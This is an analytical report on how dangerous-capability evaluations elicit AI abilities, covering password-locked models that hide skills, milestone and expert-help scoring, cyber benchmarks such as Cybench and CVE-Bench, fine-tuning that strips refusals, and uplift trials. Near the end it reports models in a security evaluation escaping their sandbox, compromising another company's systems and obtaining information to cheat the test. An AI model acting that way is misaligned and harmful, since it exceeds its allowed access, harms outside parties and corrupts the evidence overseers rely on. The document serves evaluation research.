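Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the boundary between bringing out a skill and creating one depends on the budget for sampling, search and training. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation expands the set. An answer that appears once in a million attempts may be inside the set for a large company and outside it for an individual. The set also depends on the prompt, so a procedure the model would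 almost never produce on its own may become easy once the prompt describes it.

### A hidden skill is not a missing method

A password or a set of instructions can each help a model succeed at a task it had failed, but the password adds no information about the task. Greenblatt and colleagues draw this distinction by defining a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator but can't give it a French–English dictionary. Written instructions for a procedure the model doesn't know are closer to the dictionary.

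Password-locked models therefore test only one of several reasons for failure. The table compares three models that all fail a test on their own.

| Model | After fine-tuning on a few demonstrations | With written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the procedure, then had it locked | Usually succeeds | Depends on the lock |
| Never learned the procedure but can follow it | Uncertain | Succeeds |
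| Can't follow the procedure | Probably fails | Fails |

The stress tests show that a few good demonstrations can usually bring out a deliberately hidden skill, but not that they would reveal a procedure the model never learned but could follow. A model with a hidden skill only needs the demonstrations to identify which of two learned behaviours to use, whereas a model that never learned the procedure would have to infer it from them. Evidence is mixed on whether training can achieve this. Qu and colleagues got poor results from fine-tuning on human solutions to hard mathematics problems, while Cai and colleagues combined small sets of worked solutions with reinforcement learning and extended what models could solve.

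An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on a few demonstrations and sees no improvement can't rule out that clear instructions would work. Giving the model those instructions is a more direct test.

### Where elicitation can fall short

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One is to estimate the most that a person could get a model to do, including by showing it a method. How well a test does this depends mainly on whether the testers have at least as much skill and time as the people they stand in for. The other is to estimate what a model might do by itself if something in real use brought out a skill that the tests had missed. Most of the analysis concerns the second purpose, but several of its points apply to any test that relies on fine-tuning.

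Good demonstrations are expensive, so evaluators may have too few of them. The demonstrations may also suit people better than models. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might give up a strategy that works better for it. Similarly, in the task of explaining mistakes, the reference explanations were good, but the locked model did better with answers from its own strong version.

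Some abilities may also be hard to bring out by training. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learns on the job by updating its internal state. The model might be trained on only a few days of such learning and still generalize to a month. Training it directly on month-long tasks might fail, because training methods often have trouble with very long sequences. Evaluators could therefore miss the ability even with plenty of demonstrations. This example is speculative, but it shows why success on short, fixed questions may not carry over to long tasks.

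Stress tests also need a known level of performance to compare against. They can show whether an elicitation method restores that level, but not whether the model could do better still. With a password-locked model, researchers can measure that level by using the password. For a model that can follow a procedure but not find it, they could measure performance with good instructions, take the instructions away, and see whether fine-tuning or other prompts reach the same score. To improve these tests, Greenblatt and colleagues suggest hiding a skill that emerges when a model combines simpler things it has learned, instead of one that researchers trained into it directly.

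## How much help dangerous-capability evaluations give the model

Every dangerous-capability evaluation gives the model some help. It states a goal and usually supplies tools. It may also start the model partway through the task, tell it where to look, or train it on similar problems. In a few evaluations, researchers have counted this help or compared results with and without it, much as SkillsBench did for professional tasks.

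### Milestones and bits of help

In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how likely the company's Gemini 1.0 models were to complete long tasks that they almost always failed. Some of these tasks tested whether a model could acquire resources or set up its own computing infrastructure. Running a whole task many times measures such a small chance poorly, because every attempt may fail.

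The milestone method divides a task into stages the model must pass in order. Evaluators run the model several times at each stage, starting with the earlier stages already complete. They then multiply the stages' success rates to estimate the chance of finishing the whole task. If a task has four stages and the model passes each one 10% of the time, it finishes about once in 10,000 attempts. Ten runs at each stage would produce an average of one success per stage, so 40 short runs can give a rough estimate that would otherwise take many thousands of long ones.

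If the model failed every run at a stage, a human expert helped it. Each time the model had to act, it proposed several actions, ranked by the probability it assigned them, and the expert chose the first one that seemed likely to make progress. Phuong and colleagues measured this help in bits.

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a model picking at random would make the same choice one time in eight. If the task requires ten such choices, the expert supplies 30 bits, and a model picking at random would get all ten right about once in a billion attempts. In general, if the expert supplies b bits, the model's estimated success rate without the expert is 2^(−b).

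The method assigns fewer bits to actions near the top of the model's ranking, since the model was more likely to take those anyway. For example, if it assigns log₂(i(i + 1)) bits to the action ranked i, the first action gets 1 bit, the second 2.6 bits and the eighth 6.2 bits.

The expert could only choose among actions the model had proposed, and could not explain a method. Bits therefore estimate how far the model is from finishing the task alone, not how well it would do with written instructions. Such instructions might make the right action the model's first choice at every step.

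### What a record of failures can rule out

Two Gemini models failed all ten runs at every stage of a four-stage task, "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the task in a single trial was below one in 2,700. But someone who wanted to misuse a model could try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used the same failures to calculate how many attempts could be made while keeping the total risk of success below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. They count each try at one stage as an attempt.

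The record covers 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps every stage it has passed.

The difference is so large because ten failures at each stage are still consistent with a success rate of about 8.8% per stage. At that rate, a model would fail 40 times in a row with a probability of 2.5%. If it had to pass all four stages in a row, it would do so about six times in 100,000. If it kept its progress, it would need only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them within 11 attempts would be above 1%.

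A person can provide this kind of help without knowing the method. They only need to recognize when each stage is complete, save the model's work, and restart the model from there.

The calculation assumes that the model can't skip stages or reach the goal by another route. It also assumes that the model is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than when evaluators start it from a prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the evaluation doesn't test these assumptions. They also cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that using milestones can lead to underestimates.

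Højmark and colleagues ran ten tasks both in stages and from start to finish, with 100 runs of each. The two estimates of the success rate generally agreed when a full run counted as a success only if the model passed the milestones in order. When any correct final answer counted, the true success rate was outside the milestone method's 97.5% range on seven of the ten tasks, because the model often found routes that the milestones left out. The milestone method is more reliable when a task has only one sensible sequence of stages.

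Højmark and colleagues also found that the number of bits of expert help bore little relation to the true success rate. One reason is that every step counts as at least one bit, even if the model's first choice is almost always right. Adding 20 trivial steps to a task would cut the estimated chance of success to less than a millionth of what it was, although the true chance would barely change. They suggested that the expert should instead count how many of the proposed actions would make progress. If all eight would, the step leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

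### Splitting a task into questions

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) tests models on the same 40 tasks with and without guidance. The tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams exploit weaknesses planted in software to find a secret string, the flag. In the unguided version, the model gets a goal and some files. In the guided version, it also answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the weakness. The last question asks for the flag itself, so both versions have the same final goal.

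| Model | Found the flag unguided | Found the flag with guiding questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The average rose only from 9.7% to 10.9%. One task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the average gain was about half a task per model. Each model had one attempt at each task, and differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance.

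Guidance helped more when Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts and tried four ways of connecting them to the computer. The average score across the eight combinations rose from 15.9% to 20.0%. The largest gains were 10 points for GPT-4o and 7.5 points for Claude, both with a more flexible terminal. With that terminal, the hardest task Claude solved went from one that took the fastest human team 11 minutes to one that took just over two hours.

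Some of these gains may come from extra actions rather than from the questions. A model could take up to 15 actions in an unguided run and up to five per question in a guided run, so guided runs allowed more actions on any task with more than three questions.

Guiding questions also give much less help than instructions, because they direct the model's attention but leave it to find the answers. On the hardest task, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, the questions pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out. This was partly a failure of execution, like the failures on the long arithmetic procedures that Panda and colleagues tested.

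The Cybench comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because a guided run can't show any improvement when a model already scores 100% unaided. AI World reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card*, solved all the challenges on its first attempt. Anthropic had already called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" after testing Claude Opus 4.6.

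### Describing the flaw

Another benchmark, *CVE-Bench* (2025), tests whether models can exploit known security flaws in 40 real web applications. In the "zero-day" condition, the model has to find the flaw on its own. In the "one-day" condition, it gets a high-level description of the flaw from a public vulnerability database, but no steps for exploiting it.

*CyberEvolver* (2026) collects the published results. In March 2025, the best agents succeeded on 8% of the applications without the description of the flaw and 7% with it. With repeated attempts counted, the rates were 10% and 12.5%, a difference of one application. The agents usually could not exploit a flaw even when they knew roughly what it was, so finding it was not their main obstacle.

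Errors in the benchmark affected scores much more than the description did. An audit in July 2025 estimated that an agent given the description could score about 57.5% before a fix to the grading and 12.5% after it. Comparing aided and unaided scores is only useful if the grading program reliably distinguishes real successes from false ones.

By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% without a description of the flaw or access to the source code. OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 applications, so this result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, a description could have added at most ten percentage points.

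OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company retired both CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag tests because models had nearly reached the maximum scores. The replacement tests give the model different amounts of information.

| Test | What the model receives | What it still has to do | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Source code, a description of a known flaw and the official fix | Exploit the flaw | 100% |
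| ExploitGym | Source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it | Exploit the flaw | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code | Find a flaw and exploit it | 45.5% (10 of 22) |
| Expert-led tests | Source code, standard tools and a goal | Find flaws and combine them into a working attack | Succeeded against a browser and an operating system |

The ExploitGym figure comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The difference between the scores doesn't measure how much a description helps, because the tests use different software and different rules for success. For example, ExploitBench combines five attempts at each flaw and gives partial credit, while ExploitGym gives no credit for an incomplete attack.

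What a model remembers from training can also affect the results. On one ExploitBench task, Astra received a description of a flaw and its fix but failed to exploit the flaw. It then recalled a different known flaw and used that one to gain control, so it did not pass because of the description. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, where it did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

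### Fine-tuning as a worst-case test

Developers can also help a model by training it further. This is especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone can download and change the weights, and the developer can't take them back. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

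They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while working on questions from public and internal collections. In early tests, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used another model to insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a browser, and kept the professional-level challenges for testing.

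Training raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The trained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the rest. It scored about the same as o3 on average across four other tests, made by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It remained below expert level at finding mistakes in protocols, despite training specifically on that skill.

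The gains in cybersecurity were so small that they could have been due to chance. On five simulated computer networks, which required several connected steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. The model also underused the hints. These are mostly problems with carrying out a plan, so a better description of the attack might not have helped much.

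They tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores. One was fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model, and another was having gpt-oss propose several next actions and pick the best. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how much repeated attempts would help, using the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt, and α accounts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. With α = 1, the attempts are independent, as in the ordinary formula for pass@k. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only ten independent ones. From their data, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would find it harder to do so unnoticed on someone else's system.

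The study was an unusually thorough attempt to elicit the model's capabilities, but it did not establish the most the model could do. Wallace and colleagues note that they had little training data and simple tools, and that OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the pretraining text, which an attacker might put back. The study is also better evidence about what further training can add than about what an expert's written method can. The hints on the simulated networks were the closest it came to testing a written method, and they were the only help that raised those scores above zero.

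### When people follow the model's instructions

In some threat scenarios, the model supplies the method and a person carries it out. Evaluators call the benefit to the person uplift, and they measure it by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which novices worked through biology tasks in a physical laboratory. Access to language models did not make participants more likely to complete a particular sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome the researchers had specified in advance. But few people in either group finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

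Further analysis suggested that participants with access to models found it easier to start tasks and got further through the protocols. This result is less certain because the researchers had not chosen it as the main outcome. The choice of measure matters, because a trial that counts only completed work can find no effect even if models help people get closer to finishing.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may teach hands-on skills, such as keeping samples sterile, better than text does. They also warn that benchmarks with questions written by experts may overstate how useful a model is to people without training.

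The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a late-2026 model would help. It also doesn't show how much an expert could help a model. An expert might know which question to ask, notice a mistake in the answer and do the physical work that the novices found hard.

### How developers test models in 2026

Whether an evaluation should give the model help depends on the risk it is meant to measure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "High" level in biology partly by how much a model could help novices create known threats. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can break into many well-protected systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. An unaided score is the right measure for the Critical cybersecurity threshold because that threshold concerns what the model can do alone.

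OpenAI applied this rule strictly in its expert-led tests of GPT-6 Astra. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke into a test version of a browser after 29 hours. When the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

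According to the same document, human researchers normally direct such work, share what they know and stop the model from following dead ends. The tests excluded this help by design. They are strong evidence of what Astra can do alone, but they don't show how much faster or further it would get with an expert.

Some of the risks OpenAI considers involve human help. OpenAI considers attackers with ample resources as well as smaller groups, and assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time or cost of an attack. A skilled attacker could point the model at a promising part of a program, as human researchers do in ordinary work.

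Developers also try to keep refusals from lowering the score, often by testing a "helpful-only" version trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 on a simulated influence campaign and found it well below the level needed to run an operation by itself. In September 2026, Anthropic ran this kind of test on a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1.

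Refusals can make a model look much less capable than it is. On OpenAI's test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the test, and the adjusted score assumes it would have done equally well on those questions. A helpful-only version can answer them, so its score doesn't depend on that assumption.

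However, a helpful-only version isn't always the strongest. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On another biological prediction test, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. OpenAI reported the higher score in each case. Removing refusals only gets a model to attempt a task, and the extra training may slightly change its other abilities.

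Repeated attempts and larger budgets can matter more. When the security company Irregular tested Astra on ten long hacking scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best average results as of June were 0.1 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and 1.4 steps with 100 million, both by Claude Opus 4.6 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*).

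Differences in testing conditions might also explain why evaluators get different results on the same model. In Irregular's tests, Astra didn't successfully attack any fully protected targets, but OpenAI's own experts saw it succeed against a widely used browser and an operating system. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI gave it web access and many hours to work. The targets also differed, so it isn't clear which differences mattered.

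Google DeepMind aims to elicit capabilities with roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make. That would include giving the model any method such a person could find or write down. An evaluation that uses a helpful-only model with good tools and a large budget meets only part of that target if nobody has also given the model the method.

### What outside evaluators can try

Outside evaluators often have less access to a model than its developer does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to tokens. White-box access is full access, including the ability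 to fine-tune the model.

Evaluators often get only black-box access, and they usually have days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days, and sometimes outside evaluators get no access before release.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Access can be appropriate if it reflects best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these standards in practical terms. They propose interpreting best practice as black-box access with minimal information, the state of the art as grey-box access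 with substantial information, and the more innovative approach as white-box access with comprehensive information. They expect the standards to change.

Evaluators with only black-box access can't fine-tune the model or change its internal state, so they can't use several of the methods that revealed hidden skills in password-locked models. They may also be unable to tell whether a low score comes from a refusal, unless the developer provides a helpful-only version.

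Results also depend on which version of a model evaluators receive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April 2026. Some evaluations used the early version, and some people concluded from them that Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which was true of that version.

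Comparing a model with and without written instructions requires only black-box access, because the instructions go in the prompt. The harder requirements are time and expertise. Someone has to write a good method for each task, check that it is correct, and run the model often enough in both conditions to separate a real difference from chance, all of which is hard to do in less than a week.

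## Do evaluations misjudge what a model could do once shown how?

Arguments that a model is safe often assume that if it doesn't show a dangerous capability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. The difference between finding a procedure and carrying it out suggests an argument against this assumption:

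1. Models can follow some procedures that they would not find.
2. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly record unaided scores.
3. After a model's release, someone may supply the procedure.
4. Evaluations therefore understate what the model makes possible.

The conclusion is almost certainly true in a weak sense. A model that passes a test fairly can do the task, but one that fails might still pass with a better prompt, so a score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. It is harder to tell whether the gap between the score and the model's actual ability is large enough to change a decision about release or safeguards. That depends on how well each premise holds for dangerous tasks.

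### Checking the premises

There is good evidence that models can follow procedures for specialist computer work that they would not find on their own. On one SkillsBench task, agents never detected the intrusions in network data without help but succeeded 81.5% of the time with a skill file. The evidence is much weaker for dangerous tasks. The guiding questions in Cybench and the descriptions of flaws in CVE-Bench raised overall scores by about four percentage points at most. The models tested are now old, and neither kind of help explained how to carry out the attack, so the small gains don't show what full instructions would have done.

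Evaluators give models tools and sometimes other help, but they seldom report how much a written method would change the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to the configuration tested unless it also describes how those capabilities were elicited. It cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that elicitation mattered much more than model version on some agent tasks. Leaving out a useful kind of help could therefore distort a result as much as testing an outdated model.

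Hofstätter and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have found ways to get more out of a model after its release in numerous cases, sometimes long after. People also write many procedures for models to follow, but the public skill files that Liu and colleagues collected helped little on specific tasks, so a useful one probably has to come from someone who knows the task well.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if lacking the method held the model back and nothing else about the test made its score too high.

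### Two models with the same score

Suppose model A finds the right method in 2% of attempts and then carries it out successfully 60% of the time. Model B finds the method in 60% of attempts but then carries it out successfully only 2% of the time. Both score 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2% unaided.

Let f be the chance that a model finds the method and c the chance that it then carries the method out. For simplicity, we assume that instructions raise f to 1 and leave c unchanged, so the aided score is c.

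| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the method (f) | 2% | 60% |
| Carries it out (c) | 60% | 2% |
| Unaided score (f × c) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Score when shown the method (c) | 60% | 2% |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of success, unaided | 249 | 249 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of success, shown the method | 4 | 149 |

The aided score is 1/f times the unaided score, which is 50 times for A and about 1.7 times for B. An evaluator who sees only the 1.2% can't tell which factor applies. More sampling doesn't help, because if attempts are independent, both models have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

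Reading the failed attempts is more useful. About 60% of B's failures use the right method and go wrong later, compared with fewer than 1% of A's. This check works only if the evaluator knows the right method and the model's written working reflects what it actually tried.

Instructions matter most to an attacker when each attempt is expensive or might alert the target, because they reduce the number of attempts needed from 249 to four. An attacker who can run hundreds of attempts in private and can tell when one works may succeed with A without instructions.

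Real instructions rarely affect only whether a model finds the method. Some SkillsBench files included a working script, which made the procedure easier to carry out, and others led agents away from a better approach. An evaluator also can't safely estimate c from the few unaided attempts in which the model found the method, because those may be the easiest cases. Suppose A finds the method on only two tasks out of 100, and would carry it out 60% of the time on those two but only 10% of the time on the other 98. Its unaided score is still 1.2%, but instructions for every task would raise it only to 11%. Evaluators therefore have to measure the aided score directly.

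### Who needs the model if they know the method?

Once an expert has written out a dangerous procedure, any number of novices can paste it into a prompt, far more than the expert could help in person. The model may therefore matter even if the expert doesn't need it to carry out the procedure. The expert needn't intend harm, since a method published for legitimate work might be enough.

This reply is incomplete because novices could also follow the instructions themselves. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as tests of what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. For novices who have the instructions, the model's contribution is the difference between what they achieve with the instructions alone and what they achieve with the model as well.

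Suppose 1% of novices succeed with no help, 5% with the instructions, 3% with the model and 40% with both. The model would add two percentage points in a trial where nobody had the instructions, but 35 in one where everyone did. If 38% succeeded with the instructions alone, the model would add only two points in the second trial, even if the model itself scored very well when given help.

The objection is strongest for procedures that require physical work, because a model can't handle laboratory equipment for a novice. But if an attack runs entirely on a computer, the model can carry out the steps itself, so a novice with good instructions might need very little skill.

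### When the hint does the work

If a hint is long enough, the model's score with it measures what the hint contains rather than what the model can do. Evaluators can reduce this problem by measuring how much information the hint contains.

Naming one of 64 equally plausible methods supplies six bits of information. Model A has a 2% chance of finding its method, so it needs −log₂(0.02), or about 5.6 bits, to identify it, while model B needs only 0.7. A hint of about six bits could therefore raise A's success rate from 1.2% to 60%. It would be hard to argue that so little information did the task for A.

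The hint is valuable because it comes from someone who knows which method is right. A novice who had to guess, giving each of the 64 methods four attempts, would need up to 256 attempts, which is no better than leaving A to search alone.

A hint that gives a full procedure and a working script may contain thousands of bits, which makes it harder to judge how much the model contributed. One check is to give the same hint to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does just as well, the success probably came mostly from the hint. If the hint is public and older models can use it, the danger already exists, and a developer would do little to reduce it by withholding the new model.

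### Revealing a skill or teaching one

Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty because it may teach a model a skill instead of revealing one it already has. The number of demonstrations it takes is a clue to which has happened, and Donoway and colleagues use simple models of learning to explain why.

Suppose a model can already apply any of m rules but doesn't know which one the task requires. An example that fits only one of them removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or ten bits if there are 1,024 rules. One demonstration can therefore produce a large improvement.

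Learning a skill with many separate parts takes longer. If each demonstration shows one of n parts at random, the average number needed to see every part is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 20 parts, this is about 72 demonstrations. A model that depends on seeing each part will keep failing some cases until it has seen nearly all the parts. These examples are deliberately simplified, so they don't provide a cutoff for real models. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or converting answers to a standard form before scoring, so that the measurement doesn't include learning the format.

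The type of training also doesn't show whether a model already had a capability. Li and Liu argue that demonstrations can create a capability if they contain information the model lacked, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common. They also distinguish rare behaviours that extra sampling can find from those that require a series of unlikely steps. A model might produce the first kind after a thousand attempts but need a demonstration or an intermediate reward to produce the second.

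An attacker has no reason to care whether 20 demonstrations revealed a skill or taught it. For estimating risk, the number of demonstrations is best treated as a measure of the effort an attacker needs. One expert might write 20 in a few weeks, but 100,000 would require a large organisation or a program that can generate them. The distinction between revealing and teaching matters more for explaining where a model's abilities came from and predicting what else the same training might bring out.

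### Tests that are tidier than reality

Evaluations can also overstate what a model can do. A test usually has a clear goal, working tools and a definite end, while a real attack may involve missing information, broken equipment and people who respond to it.

This error doesn't simply cancel the error from missing instructions, because the same test score can be too low for one model and too high for another. Suppose every success rate is a tenth as high in real conditions as in the test. With instructions, model A would then succeed 6% of the time in real conditions and model B 0.2%. Their shared test score of 1.2% would be a fifth of A's real success rate and six times B's.

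Any set of tests is also limited in what it can guarantee. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define a capability by a model's performance across a family of tasks. They prove that estimating performance in m unrelated environments to within an error e takes a number of tests that grows at least in proportion to m/e². An evaluator can infer little from good results in one laboratory or on one computer network about performance in another without knowing what the two have in common.

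The problem is worse for capabilities that require following a rule in every case. If a program adds correctly on all but 100 of about a million possible inputs, a random test will find an error only about once in 10,000 tries. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that for sufficiently general kinds of program, even choosing the questions cleverly can't do much better. A few perfect answers therefore don't show that a model has mastered a procedure. But an evaluator concerned about misuse may not need to establish mastery, because a model that works half the time can still be dangerous.

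### What AI mathematics shows about finding methods

Leading models now find many methods without help, which weakens the argument. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are a good test of this claim, because many have computer-checked proofs and some of the mathematicians involved described what they contributed.

On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from an internal model. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average computation used was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards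 a proof for years. She found that the model's proof relied on a completely new and bizarre construction, Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. The model can't simply have recalled that method from a textbook.

In November, three computer scientists published a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers then checked and simplified the proof. This is close to the opposite of model B, because GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the method and people did some of the later work.

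The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, involved much more guidance. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He says Claude then moved ahead, making many suggestions that astonished him.

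Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided the work over several months. Alpöge's account supports the view that this guidance mattered, but doesn't show that it was necessary. A fair comparison would give the same model the same computing budget without Alpöge's guidance. The case still illustrates how much a model can add after an expert chooses the direction.

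The amount of guidance given to models seems to have fallen during 2026. In February, OpenAI submitted proof attempts for First Proof, a set of ten mathematics problems. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes manual interactions between staff and the models. By October, a single prompt was usually enough for the results OpenAI published. The problems were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but we would expect such a drop if models were getting better at finding methods.

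The October successes also came from a much larger set of attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 published problems and special cases for another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of all the problems it was given. It might solve some of the rest with only a pointer from a mathematician, but it might fail on others even with a detailed plan.

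OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much help most of the prompts contained. One of the most important results, which rules out certain exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. Without this information, a count of successes measures what the model and its operators achieved together, but not exactly what the model would do if given only a statement of the problem.

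Mathematics may also favour models that can search, because a proof checker can definitively test whether a proof is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitively test. Cybersecurity often meets that condition. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw. They also obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation, which could have inflated their score.

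Better searching narrows the gap between scores with and without instructions on tasks that used to be hard for models. If model A's chance of finding the method rose from 2% to 50%, its unaided score would rise to 30%, and instructions would only double it. But the gap could remain large on harder tasks, or in fields such as laboratory biology where checking an idea takes weeks of physical work.

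### Is the error systematic?

On specialist computer tasks, the evidence supports the claim that unaided scores systematically understate capability, meaning that when they are wrong, they are mostly too low. Every combination of model and harness in the first version of SkillsBench improved with human-written instructions, and the selection of tasks is unlikely to explain such consistent gains.

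Dangerous-capability evaluations have shown errors in both directions. Refusals and small computing budgets have lowered scores, while a grading error in CVE-Bench raised them.

Whether a test overstates or understates risk can also depend on what it measures. *FUSE* (2026) argues that knowledge tests alone overstate risk because a model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it. Refusal rates alone can understate risk because a model that refuses most requests may give usable instructions in response to the few it answers. *FUSE* therefore reports knowledge, resistance to misuse and the severity of harmful answers separately rather than as one combined score.

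The likely error also depends on who has the model and what they can do with it.

| Who uses the model | Help they can add | Likely error in an unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with open weights | Written methods, fine-tuning, private attempts and techniques invented later | Too low for skilled users, and the gap may grow |
| A group that steals the weights | The same, probably with expert knowledge and a large budget | Too low, perhaps by the most |
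| A customer of a monitored service | Written methods, but fewer unnoticed attempts | Too low for capability, though safeguards may reduce the actual risk |
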